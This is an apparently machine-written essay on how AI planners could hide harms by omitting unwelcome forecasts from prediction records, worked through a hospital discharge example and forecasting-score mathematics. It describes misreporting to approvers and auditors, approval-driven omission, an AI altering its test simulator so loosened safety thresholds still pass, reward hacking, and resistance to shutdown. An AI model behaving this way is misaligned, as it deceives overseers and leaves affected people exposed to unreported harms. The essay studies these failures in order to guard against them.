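# Selective choice of predicted outcomes as a way for AI planners to hide harms

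## How can an accurate prediction record hide a harm?

An AI planner proposes a course of action and forecasts its effects. Whoever decides on the plan can ask for the forecasts in writing, and someone can later compare them with what happened. But if the planner also chooses which effects to forecast, it can list only those that are welcome or easy to predict. All of its forecasts may then prove correct despite omitting a harm it expected.

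The approver is the person or body that decides whether the plan goes ahead. After execution, an auditor compares the planner's forecasts with what happened. Both use the prediction record, the list of forecasts that the planner writes down for approval.

### From proposal to audit

Suppose a hospital network asks an AI planner to shorten waiting times, and the planner proposes discharging patients earlier. It predicts nine benefits, such as shorter queues in the emergency department and fewer cancelled operations, each with a 95% chance. It also estimates a 40% chance that readmissions of elderly patients will rise, and a 98% chance that two rural clinics will lose appointments because their nurses will be busy with follow-up visits for the newly discharged patients. The planner records only the nine benefits.

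The planner has eleven forecasts when it submits its proposal, but it writes only nine in the prediction record and leaves out the harm to the two clinics. The network's board, as approver, reads the plan and the nine forecasts, finds nothing to object to and approves the plan. When the hospitals carry it out, wards send patients home sooner, queues shorten, and the two clinics cancel appointments. A year later the auditor checks each recorded forecast against what happened, such as whether the queues shortened. The board and the auditor both rely on the same nine forecasts, none of which is about clinics, so neither finds the harm. The clinics' patients know about the cancellations, and some will complain, but rural clinics lose appointments for many reasons, and nothing in the record ties these losses to the discharge plan.

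Suppose all nine forecasts come true. The auditor will probably score them with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. The *Brier score* page in the documentation of scores, a software package for checking forecasts, describes it as the most common measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events such as rain. A 95% forecast that comes true scores 0.0025, so the planner's average is close to perfect.

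The auditor may also ask about calibration. The forum post *Simple Forecasting Metrics?* explains that what a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. Judging this takes many forecasts. A calibrated planner that keeps giving 95% should miss about once in twenty, so nine hits out of nine are consistent with that rate but don't establish it. The mix of queues, operations and staff costs makes calibration even harder to judge. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) note that the usual ways of extracting calibration from the Brier score assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, and don't readily apply to varied topics and time spans.

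Both measures apply only to forecasts that exist. The hospital's record falls short on coverage, the share of a plan's important effects that the record mentions. If all eleven effects are important, coverage is nine out of eleven, or 82%, even though the record mentions neither of the two harms. The auditor cannot calculate coverage, either overall or for harms alone, because the record lists only nine effects and only the planner has the full list of eleven.

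The board receives a report that nine out of nine forecasts were correct, and it will rightly conclude that the planner understands hospitals. It may also conclude that the plan did no damage because no forecast failed, but this does not follow. The board now has a reason to examine the next proposal less closely, and other networks have a reason to copy the discharge plan. If the planner had listed the clinics, it would have faced a harder meeting with the board, but its score would have been almost the same.

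### Four things an auditor may face

Now suppose readmissions of elderly patients rise after the plan. What the auditor can find depends on what the planner expected and what it wrote down.

| Case | What the planner expected | What the record contains | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| False forecast | No rise | "Readmissions will not rise: 95%" | A clear miss |
| Forecast too vague to fail | Perhaps some rise | "No significant effect on older patients" | A quarrel over "significant" |
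| Omitted effect | A 40% chance of a rise | Nothing | Nothing to compare |
| Unforeseen effect | The question never came up | Nothing | Nothing to compare |

Audits are best at catching false forecasts, and AI systems make many of them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, estimated their chances of having succeeded. After finishing the work, agents running on Google's Gemini put their chances at 77%, but only 22% of the attempts had succeeded. An auditor can catch this serious error by comparing the two numbers.

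Vague forecasts have long been a problem among human forecasters. When Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft, he predicted that the iPhone would win no significant market share, and the remark often appears on lists of the worst technology predictions. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* explains that the prediction is harder to judge than it looks because the iPhone has 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the world market for all mobile phones, and Ballmer did not specify which market he meant. An auditor can at least see that a forecast is vague and demand a number and a date next time.

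*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives an example of an unforeseen effect. A household robot opens a window to let out smoke, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill and spreads the mess around the room. The robot's plan for the smoke was sound, but the robot never considered the papers. No rule about honest reporting would have helped, because the robot had no prediction about the papers to report.

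A prediction record omits an effect in the same way whether the planner failed to foresee it or foresaw it and left it out. The cases of the robot's papers and the hospital's clinics differ only in what the planner expected. That expectation is part of the planner's latent knowledge, which is what an AI system knows but the people questioning it cannot observe. An auditor needs to know which case they are facing because the remedies have little in common. Better forecasting would have saved the papers but not the clinics, since the planner already considered their loss 98% likely. The hospital's board also lost the chance to refuse the plan, or to approve it and hire two more nurses, a chance the robot's owner never had.

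The line between omitted and unforeseen effects is not perfectly sharp. In 1936, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five sources of unanticipated consequences. The third, after ignorance and error, is the "imperious immediacy of interest". The Communication Initiative's *Unintended Consequences* explains that this is when a person wants the intended result so much that they choose to ignore other effects, and that such wilful ignorance is very different from true ignorance. A planner could do something similar by never running the forecast for the rural clinics. It would then have no expectation to leave out, and the lost appointments would count as unforeseen, even though it could easily have foreseen them. An arrangement that discourages a planner from recording bad news may also discourage it from looking for any.

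### Why anyone wants such records

Prediction records appeal to people because plans are hard to judge directly. A board that cannot follow every calculation behind a discharge schedule can still understand a prediction about the schedule's effects and check later whether it came true.

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a procedure of this kind in a comment beneath Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The AI works out a plan and displays it in readable form. People ask questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" and adjust the program if the plan looks destructive. Once a plan looks safe, they implement it by other means. They repeat this until they are confident that the system reliably produces safe plans. Karnofsky wrote that more automation may then be in order, so a good record could lead people to give the system more freedom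 to act.

In Karnofsky's version, people choose which effects to ask about. A board member who thought to ask about rural clinics would have learned about the appointments. Karnofsky also stipulated that the answers should come from a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. The hospital's planner meets neither condition if it picks the effects itself and its developers have trained it to win approval.

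Later work contains similar ideas. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions a "preview" function, with which an AI describes what it will do before doing it. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that part of the problem of safe planning is letting a user ask further questions to confirm that a plan is acceptable.

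In May 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd published *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that has goals, understands itself and keeps learning. Herd argued that developers should build the first such systems to follow instructions rather than try to give them a full set of human values. The system's central goal would be to do what its principal, the person in charge, means by an instruction, and to check with that person before doing anything consequential. Part of the checking is an internal review that predicts the consequences. Herd compares the system to a good employee, who does not raise the sales of one product by ruining those of another, and who consults the boss about possible plans because each has different peripheral effects. The effect on the rural clinics is a peripheral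 effect of this kind.

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) thought the approach was more likely to be tried, but harder, than he had before, and listed four problems. A system focused on following its latest instruction has a reason to resist shutdown or a change of goal. It is unclear who counts as a principal, and users can trick current models into obeying them. Many people might end up commanding very powerful systems. Developers also mix instruction-following with other training aims, and the results are hard to predict. Herd wrote that forecasting consequences before acting would not be foolproof but would be "useful in proportion to that AGI's capability for prediction".

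That seems right for unforeseen effects, but it fails for omitted ones. The hospital's planner predicted very well, yet the board got no benefit from its two most important forecasts because the planner left them out. As planners improve, they learn of effects they would once have missed, and the approver's protection then depends on which of those effects they choose to report. Herd's fourth problem comes close to this one, since a planner's training might reward approval as well as obedience, but none of the four matches it exactly. In fairness to Herd, a system that did what its principal meant would list the clinics, because a board that asks for a plan's expected effects plainly means the bad ones too, whereas a system that follows the wording could list only nine effects and omit the clinics.

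A prediction record cannot list every effect of a plan, as Yudkowsky argued in reply to Karnofsky. Every action has a huge number of consequences, and people who ask about a plan's effects are asking about the ones they care about. Yudkowsky imagined two ways of getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. An AI that does not know that people value music might not count the loss as an effect. But if it reported every change, down to those in its own internal files, the listener would "be there forever". Any usable record is therefore selective, and coverage counts only important effects because leaving out something like the hospital's use of printer paper harms nobody. Yudkowsky's example depends on an AI's ignorance of human values. Today's language models have learned that patients care about appointments, so the more pressing worry is whether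 a planner will have any reason to record an effect that it recognizes as important.

Asking for a record takes little extra work, because many AI agents make forecasts anyway. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents built on large language models increasingly plan by imagining the outcomes of their actions. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents a method for training a single model to propose actions and predict their results. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the trained agent rejects a move that would leave it stuck. Such an agent has considered, and perhaps discarded, many possible futures before anyone asks it for a list. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* warns that agents may trust simulations that are too optimistic, and recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model that an action is possible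 before taking it. This check would catch a plan that cannot work, but it would not catch the discharge plan, because that plan works.

### Omission without intent

This can happen even if the planner doesn't set out to deceive. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's description of a tool that calculates which action best serves a given aim, then summarises the calculation in a user-friendly manner, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes. He saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in this summary. He may have been right, but the summary could still omit the clinics, because any summary leaves things out and something has to determine which things.

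Suppose the planner's developers adjust it after each batch of plans, reinforcing whatever it did when the board approved the plan and the audit went well. At first, the planner's records vary at random in whether they mention harms to other departments. Boards more often reject or delay plans whose records mention a harm, and auditors give worse marks to records full of uncertain forecasts, so each adjustment makes short, favorable records slightly more common. After enough rounds, the planner routinely leaves out the clinics, although no developer asked for concealment and the planner need not be trying to conceal anything. A hospital network can select for the same habit without training a planner, if it tries several and renews the contract of the one with the most approvals and the best audit history.

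This process would leave the two harms off the list for somewhat different reasons. At 98%, the loss of appointments was the safest of the eleven forecasts, and listing it would have helped the planner in an audit, so the board's likely reaction was the only reason to leave it out. The readmission forecast was also unwelcome, but listing it would have hurt the planner's accuracy score as well, because a 40% forecast scores 0.16 or worse whatever happens.

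## Why does scoring forecasts for accuracy reward leaving some out?

The hospital's planner estimated a 40% chance that readmissions of elderly patients would rise. Suppose for now that the planner is judged only by its Brier score. It can write 40% in the prediction record, write some other number, or write nothing.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Karger, Chen and colleagues chose it for this reason in *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters. If a planner believes the probability for readmissions is 40%, it should expect a score of 0.24 for writing 40% and a worse score of 0.36 for writing 5%. But if it writes nothing about readmissions, its average depends only on its other forecasts.

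### The price of an honest forecast

Suppose an event has probability q and the forecaster says so. With probability q the event happens and the forecast scores (1 − q)². Otherwise it scores q². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

This is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.25 when q is 50%. It depends only on the event, so even someone who knows the exact probability can't expect a better score.

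Each of the nine forecasts of the hospital's benefits, made at 95%, has an expected score of 0.0475. The expected score is 0.24 for the readmission forecast, about five times as high, and 0.0196 for the 98% forecast about the clinics.

| What the planner records | Expected average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nine benefits | 0.0475 |
| Nine benefits and the readmissions (40%) | 0.0668 |
| Nine benefits and the clinics (98%) | 0.0447 |
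| All eleven effects | 0.0625 |

Recording the readmissions makes the planner look less skilled, although it has the same information as before and has given the board more of it. That one candid forecast worsens its score by 0.019, which is a large difference in this field. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave the best AI model of October 2025 a score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, so the gap between them and the model was about the same size.

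Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved the general result. A forecaster who has an average Brier score of p(1 − p), with p below 50%, and wants to keep that average low should skip every event with a probability between p and 1 − p, even when they know the probability exactly. An event with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q) at best, which grows as q approaches 50%, so any event in that range has an expected score worse than the forecaster's average. The planner's score of 0.0475 is 0.05 × 0.95, so the planner should skip every event with a probability between 5% and 95%.

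Forecasters with better average scores should skip a wider range of probabilities. A forecaster with an average of 0.21 should skip events with probabilities between 30% and 70%, while one with an average of 0.0099 should skip those between 1% and 99%. The forecasters with the best records, whom an approver would most like to hear from, therefore hurt their averages the most by forecasting uncertain events.

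Those are expected losses, and a forecaster might get lucky. But Sempere and Lawsen's second theorem identifies forecasts that worsen a forecaster's average whatever happens. If the average is b², any forecast between b and 1 − b will do so, because even the better of its two possible scores is above b². Suppose the auditor has already checked the nine benefits and all of them came true, so that the planner's average is 0.0025 and b is 5%. A 40% forecast that readmissions will rise would then raise the average to 0.018 if they didn't and to 0.038 if they did.

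Recording an uncertain benefit carries the same expected penalty as recording an equally uncertain harm, and an unlikely harm carries little penalty. A 2% chance that an early discharge kills someone has the same expected score as the 98% chance that the clinics lose appointments. But a planner usually proposes a plan because it is fairly sure of the benefits, so the uncertain effects will tend to be side effects. The loss of clinic appointments is a side effect that is nearly certain, so only the board's likely reaction gives the planner a reason to hide it.

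The planner can also mention readmissions while avoiding the uncertain question. The forecast "Readmissions will not double", at 99%, has an expected score of 0.0099, and an auditor who checks topics off a list might count readmissions as covered.

Skipping questions on a forecasting website may do little damage, because another volunteer can answer them. Sempere and Lawsen also allow that forecasters may end up spending their attention where it is more useful. But nobody else is forecasting the effects of the discharge plan that the planner skips.

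### Calibration on a chosen subset

A calibration test would not show an auditor what the planner left out, because it covers only recorded forecasts. Suppose the hospital's planner submits twenty plans, each with nine benefits forecast at 95%, and omits a 40% risk in each that readmissions will rise. About 171 of the 180 benefits occur, so the planner's calibration is perfect. Readmissions rise after about eight of the plans, but this doesn't affect the result because the planner never recorded the 40% forecasts.

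If readmissions rose after sixteen of the twenty plans, a complete record would show that the planner's 40% forecast was far too low, but a record of only its benefit forecasts would still look well calibrated. A planner that is well calibrated on some set of questions can always limit its forecasts to those questions.

The planner has to choose which forecasts to leave out before the results are in. If it deleted its misses afterwards, the auditor would find that all 180 remaining forecasts came true, each with a stated probability of 95%. That should happen by chance about once in ten thousand times if the events are independent.

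Calibration can also favour the less informative of two forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners wins instead of one in ten. But the second forecast is more useful, and it gets a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

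A more detailed audit could use the Murphy decomposition, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies to AI forecasts. It splits the Brier score into reliability (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies), resolution (whether the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones) and uncertainty (how evenly the outcomes are split between happening and not happening). A calibrated planner that assigns 95% to every event it forecasts has no reliability error and no resolution. Its Brier score of 0.0475 is entirely uncertainty, which comes from the events it picked. Anyone who knew that 95% of such benefits come true could get the same score.

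Recording the readmissions too would help the planner if its score were compared with that sort of base rate. Its ten events would then have an average probability of 89.5%. Someone who gave that figure for all ten would expect to score 0.094, and the planner's 0.067 is clearly better. But the planner can get the same credit by adding events that obviously won't happen, such as the hospital closing next week, even though nobody doubted that it could tell these from the queue events.

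### How the questions change who looks skilled

Researchers who evaluate AI forecasters have run into this problem even though the AI systems they test don't choose the questions. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. One forecaster is perfect on the rare events but no better than chance on the coin flips, and averages 0.125, where lower is better. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but can predict the coin flips somewhat, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, and averages about 0.1. With ten coin flips and ninety rare events, the first forecaster averages 0.025 and the second 0.058, so their ranking reverses even though their abilities haven't changed.

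Something similar happens on ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from templates applied to statistical series, such as whether a share price will rise, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 AI submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which uses only the statistical questions. Only two did so on the market questions, one from the company Cassi AI and one anonymous. The comparison with superforecasters is rough, because they last took part in 2024 and many of the margins of error overlap. Good Judgment had complained in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that people were citing the preliminary leaderboard as proof of parity. The company has an interest in the matter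 because it sells human forecasts, but the results on the two sets of questions do differ.

A score can even change without any change in the forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, on a scale that runs to 100, although they hadn't changed any of their forecasts. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, and the newer questions were harder.

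The cleanest evidence comes from simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game, to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. They took the share of continuations in which an event happened as its true probability. Before any AI model made a forecast, they sorted the questions by this probability into rare events (5% or less) and mid-range events (between 5% and 95%).

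Of the 24 models tested, nine beat the base rate on rare events, and none did on mid-range events. The nine were the ones that gave the lowest probabilities overall, which improved their scores on rare events but worsened them on the others. All 24 scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% on the mid-range questions, yet nine beat it on the full set of binary questions. A hospital planner that tended to give harms low probabilities would score well on a list of unlikely harms, and the auditor could not tell this tendency from forecasting skill.

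### Correcting for difficulty

Even a correct forecast of an uncertain event can have a high expected Brier score, so one solution is to subtract the part due to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues do this with an "excess" Brier score, (f − q)², where f is the forecast and q is the true probability. The planner's honest forecast of 40% would then carry no penalty, provided 40% was right, and the planner would have no reason to skip the question. But Lee and colleagues know q only because they can replay the world, whereas the hospital network sees only one history for each plan.

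ForecastBench instead uses an estimate of each question's difficulty. It subtracts this estimate from the Brier score on the question and adds back the average difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Bastani and colleagues estimate difficulty from the market's score, or from how other forecasters did on the same question. Dominus cites a simulation by the benchmark's developers in which the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

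Scoring forecasters relative to the market may not remove the incentive to choose questions, and could even reverse it. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best, relative to the market, on questions where the market is least certain. A forecaster who could pick questions would therefore benefit from picking uncertain ones. The effect is weaker among strong forecasters, and it barely changed the superforecasters' result.

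Other systems compare forecasters with one another. Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events, and its *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as the average difference between one person's score and everyone else's on the same question. Answering a hard question therefore doesn't in itself lower a forecaster's Peer score. But Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with a good average on a relative score should still skip some questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Forecasting 0% beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Good forecasters tend to beat it by 0.05 or more on average, so sharing this knowledge would lower their average.

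If the platform adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, forecasters gain by copying the crowd on everything else. Suppose two people put the chance of higher readmissions at 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about hospitals, submits the average, 40%. If readmissions rise, the first two score 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better), an average of 0.40, while the copier scores 0.36. If they don't, the first two average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. Either way, the copier beats their average by 0.04. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying always beats the average score unless everyone already agrees, in which case it doesn't hurt the copier's score.

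AI models also copy forecasts. When Bastani and colleagues included market forecasts in their prompts, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Copying was sensible, because Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. Metaculus tries to prevent copying by hiding the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens. A copied forecast is nearly as unhelpful to an auditor as a blank, because it doesn't show what the planner itself expected.

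Comparing planners also gives them a reason to misreport when only the winner gains anything, as when a hospital network keeps the planner with the best audit history. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters who give an event 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By claiming more than 90%, the first forecaster would win whenever it does happen. A network that ranks its planners can therefore end up with dishonest forecasts as well as missing ones, even though the Brier score was supposed to keep forecasts honest.

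The difficulty estimate and the relative score both require other people's answers to the same question. No market exists for readmissions under one network's discharge plan. The network could hire rival forecasters, but if it gave them the planner's list, they would all leave out the same harms.

### Making blanks count

The theorem about skipping depends on averages, so another fix is to add the scores up instead. Adding Brier scores directly wouldn't work, because every forecast would make the total worse and the best record would be an empty one. The platform has to award points instead. For example, it could give each forecast 0.25, the Brier score for always saying 50%, minus the forecast's own Brier score. An honest forecast of q then earns (q − 0.5)² on average, which is never negative. The planner would expect 0.2025 points for each benefit, 0.2304 for the clinics and 0.01 for the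 readmissions.

So the planner would have a reason to record everything, but a very weak one to include readmissions, because predicting them would earn a twentieth as much as predicting another easy benefit. It would score far better by padding the list with predictions about car parks. Sempere and Lawsen describe this reward for volume in Metaculus's older points system. One of them, then among its top 50 forecasters, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months just by entering the crowd's median on every question.

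Metaculus later looked for a ranking that would suit people who answer fewer questions. When it ranked users by average score, the winners were lucky people who had answered fewer than five. When it required at least 30, nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It settled on adding scores of zero for anyone who had answered fewer than 40, until they had 40 scores. This deals with luck, but Metaculus concedes that an average can still discourage people from answering some questions. A planner required to make 40 forecasts could meet that minimum by choosing easy ones.

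The more thorough fix is to stop forecasters from choosing which questions count toward their score. Sempere and Lawsen propose making them answer every question, or filling each blank with the crowd's median forecast. Karger and colleagues adopted a version of this for ForecastBench. They give every model the same questions and treat a missing answer as the model's error. They fill blanks on market questions with the crowd's forecast and blanks on statistical questions with 50%. They acknowledge that some may consider the crowd's forecast too generous.

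A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, and an honest forecast never has a worse expected score. Suppose somebody other than the planner had put all eleven effects on the hospital's list, and blanks were scored as 50% forecasts. The planner would expect an average score of 0.0625 if it answered everything and a worse score of 0.0843 if it left both harms blank, so it could no longer improve its score by leaving forecasts out. A fixed list also stops the planner from padding its record with forecasts about car parks, although the list can include only the harms that its writer thought of.

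The incentive is uneven, however. Leaving only the clinics blank would raise the planner's average by 0.021, but leaving only the readmissions blank would raise it by less than 0.001, because a forecast of 40% is close to the default. The network could set a harsher default, such as a score of 1 for any blank, but the planner could then write 50% for readmissions with almost no effect on its score. That would at least bring readmissions to the board's attention. With the milder default, even a slight reason to avoid the subject would outweigh the gain from an honest answer.

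## How does seeking approval push harms off the list?

The hospital's planner needs both a good score and the approval of a board that can reject its plan. The effect of needing approval is easiest to see in a model without forecasts.

### A goal that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when it is harmful to give a machine an incomplete goal. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people value. True utility rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so once the machine reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People can't write down everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy goal that includes only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine then changes the world step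 by step to make the proxy as high as possible.

The machine lowers the unmentioned attributes only because they use up resources that could go to the others. If the process settles anywhere, it settles with every unmentioned attribute at its floor. The main theorem gives a condition under which this is a disaster. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing an incomplete proxy indefinitely will end below it, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one proxy that a machine can optimize fully without this guaranteed loss.

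Suppose the hospital network divides 10 units of nursing time between its emergency department (s1) and its rural clinics (s2), and true utility is ln s1 + ln s2. An even split gives a utility of 3.22. If the proxy includes only the emergency department, the machine will keep moving nurses there. Utility falls to 2.20 when the split is 9 to 1, and to −2.30 when it is 9.99 to 0.01. The emergency department improves at every step, so a report about it alone would show only improvement. If the network had started with 1 unit in the emergency department and 9 in the clinics, the same proxy would have helped at first, raising utility from 2.20 to 3.22 before lowering it again.

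Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also list three conditions that together guarantee compactness, and this example meets all of them. First, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, here exactly one unit. Third, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute, called its "sensitivity", falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and here it equals 1/s.

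The example departs from the model in one respect, because the model defines utility for all real numbers but the logarithm is undefined at zero and below. The floor for the clinics therefore has to be slightly above zero, and its height determines how far utility falls. With a floor of 0.01, utility falls to −2.30, and with a floor of one millionth, it falls to −11.5. If a rule guaranteed the clinics one unit of nursing time, utility would fall only to 2.20.

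### When the planner writes the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is about goals, so applying it to prediction records is an inference. A board that relies on the record approves plans because of the effects listed there. If developers train a planner to win approval, they are in effect training it to optimize that list, and the record serves as the proxy.

One difference is that in the model, people are the ones who omit attributes, because they can't list them all. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that such omissions become more likely when a planner learns its model of the world from data, because the person setting the goal may not know everything the model represents. They also see an opportunity, since a planner whose model represents a side effect can try to avoid it without being told. The hospital's planner has such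 a model, because it predicted a 98% chance that the clinics would lose appointments. It could use that prediction to protect the clinics or to keep them off the list.

The harm depends on whether the planner considers the list before or after choosing a plan. Suppose it has three plans, and the board adds up the value of whatever effects the record mentions.

| Plan | Benefits | Harms | True value | Value if only benefits are listed |
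|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge patients earlier and hire two nurses | 6 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Discharge patients earlier | 8 | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Discharge patients earlier and take all the clinics' nurses for follow-up visits | 10 | −15 | −5 | 10 |

A planner that picks the plan with the highest true value and then leaves harms off the list will propose hiring two nurses. The board sees a value of 6 and gets 5. It had no say over a small harm, but it still gets the best plan. A planner that searches for the combination of plan and list that the board will like best will propose taking all the clinics' nurses. The board sees a value of 10 and gets −5. If the list had to be complete, this second planner would also have proposed hiring two nurses. An auditor who checks only the listed benefits may well prefer the second planner, because its benefits were larger.

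For any given plan, the list that the board will like best includes every gain and no losses. A planner that searches over pairs therefore maximizes the sum of the gains and ignores the losses. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because it assumes a proxy that always includes the same attributes, but the two-attribute example shows a similar effect. Moving from an even split to 9.99 and 0.01 adds 0.69 to utility through the emergency department, which the list would include, and subtracts 6.21 through the clinics, which it would omit.

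It's unclear which kind of planner training would produce. Rewarding approved plans affects both which plan a planner chooses and which outcomes it forecasts, because the reward depends on both. Once a planner has learned to leave out harms, plans that shift harm to unlisted outcomes gain an advantage. A planner might therefore start by leaving harms off its lists and gradually come to choose worse plans, although this is a guess about training.

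### What survives both pressures

The Brier results showed that accuracy scoring discourages forecasts of uncertain events. Approval works against unwelcome forecasts instead, whatever their probability. To compare the two, suppose the planner also estimates a 50% chance that staff turnover will fall and a 2% chance that an early discharge will kill someone.

| Effect | Planner's estimate | What accuracy scoring favours | What approval favours |
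|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter queues | 95% | Neither | Listing it |
| Lower staff turnover | 50% | Omitting it | Listing it |
| Lost clinic appointments | 98% | Listing it | Omitting it |
| More readmissions | 40% | Omitting it | Omitting it |
| A death after early discharge | 2% | Listing it | Omitting it |

When the pressures conflict, the result depends on their relative weights. Listing the clinics would improve the planner's average score by only about 0.003, so even a very small weight on the board's displeasure would exceed the gain. The same is true of listing the small chance of a death. If the board is eager for good news, a few hopeful forecasts, such as lower staff turnover, might stay on the list, but most of what remains will be both likely and pleasant.

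Neither pressure gives the planner a reason to list the readmissions. This is unfortunate, because a board's judgement is most useful when a plan might cause serious harm. The board could decide that the shorter queues are worth the risk, or ask for a trial in one hospital first.

### Where the argument weakens

The theorem describes optimization that never stops, but real planners stop at some point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how the danger depends on the abilities of an AI with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI of this kind will do worse than one that acts blindly, unless people have given it an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

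One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal depends on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. There are fewer power cuts and the software passes its tests, but the risk of a major blackout grows. A less capable AI would struggle to get any change accepted.

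Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. Under a mild condition, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", some proxy and some degree of optimization will do better than acting blindly, however little information people supply. The law suggests that a planner making small changes to existing schedules is less dangerous than one free to redesign a whole hospital network, though it doesn't establish how much optimization is safe. The result about catastrophe also depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information needed is still enormous. Today's language models can generalize widely about what patients value, so they may need less information than the theorem implies.

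The argument also weakens when listed and unlisted outcomes rise together. If shorter queues mean that fewer elderly patients spend the night on a trolley, a planner that shortens queues will protect their health even if nobody lists it. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their model is based on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang prove that an AI agent will likewise put too little effort into anything its evaluation leaves out. Correlation between outcomes reduces the shortfall, but only perfect correlation removes it. The clinics don't get this protection, because they compete with the follow-up visits for the same nurses.

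A planner may also care about unlisted outcomes for their own sake. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent gives an unevaluated outcome a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An evaluated outcome gets λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation. Suppose w and r are both 1 in the nursing example and the evaluation covers only the emergency department. With λ at 0.5, the planner splits the nursing time 6.67 to 3.33 in the emergency department's favour, and utility is 3.10, slightly below the best possible 3.22. With λ at 0.9, the split is 9.09 to 0.91 and utility is 2.11. Utility falls sharply only as λ approaches 1. The proof shows that any λ above zero causes some distortion, but the distortion could be small.

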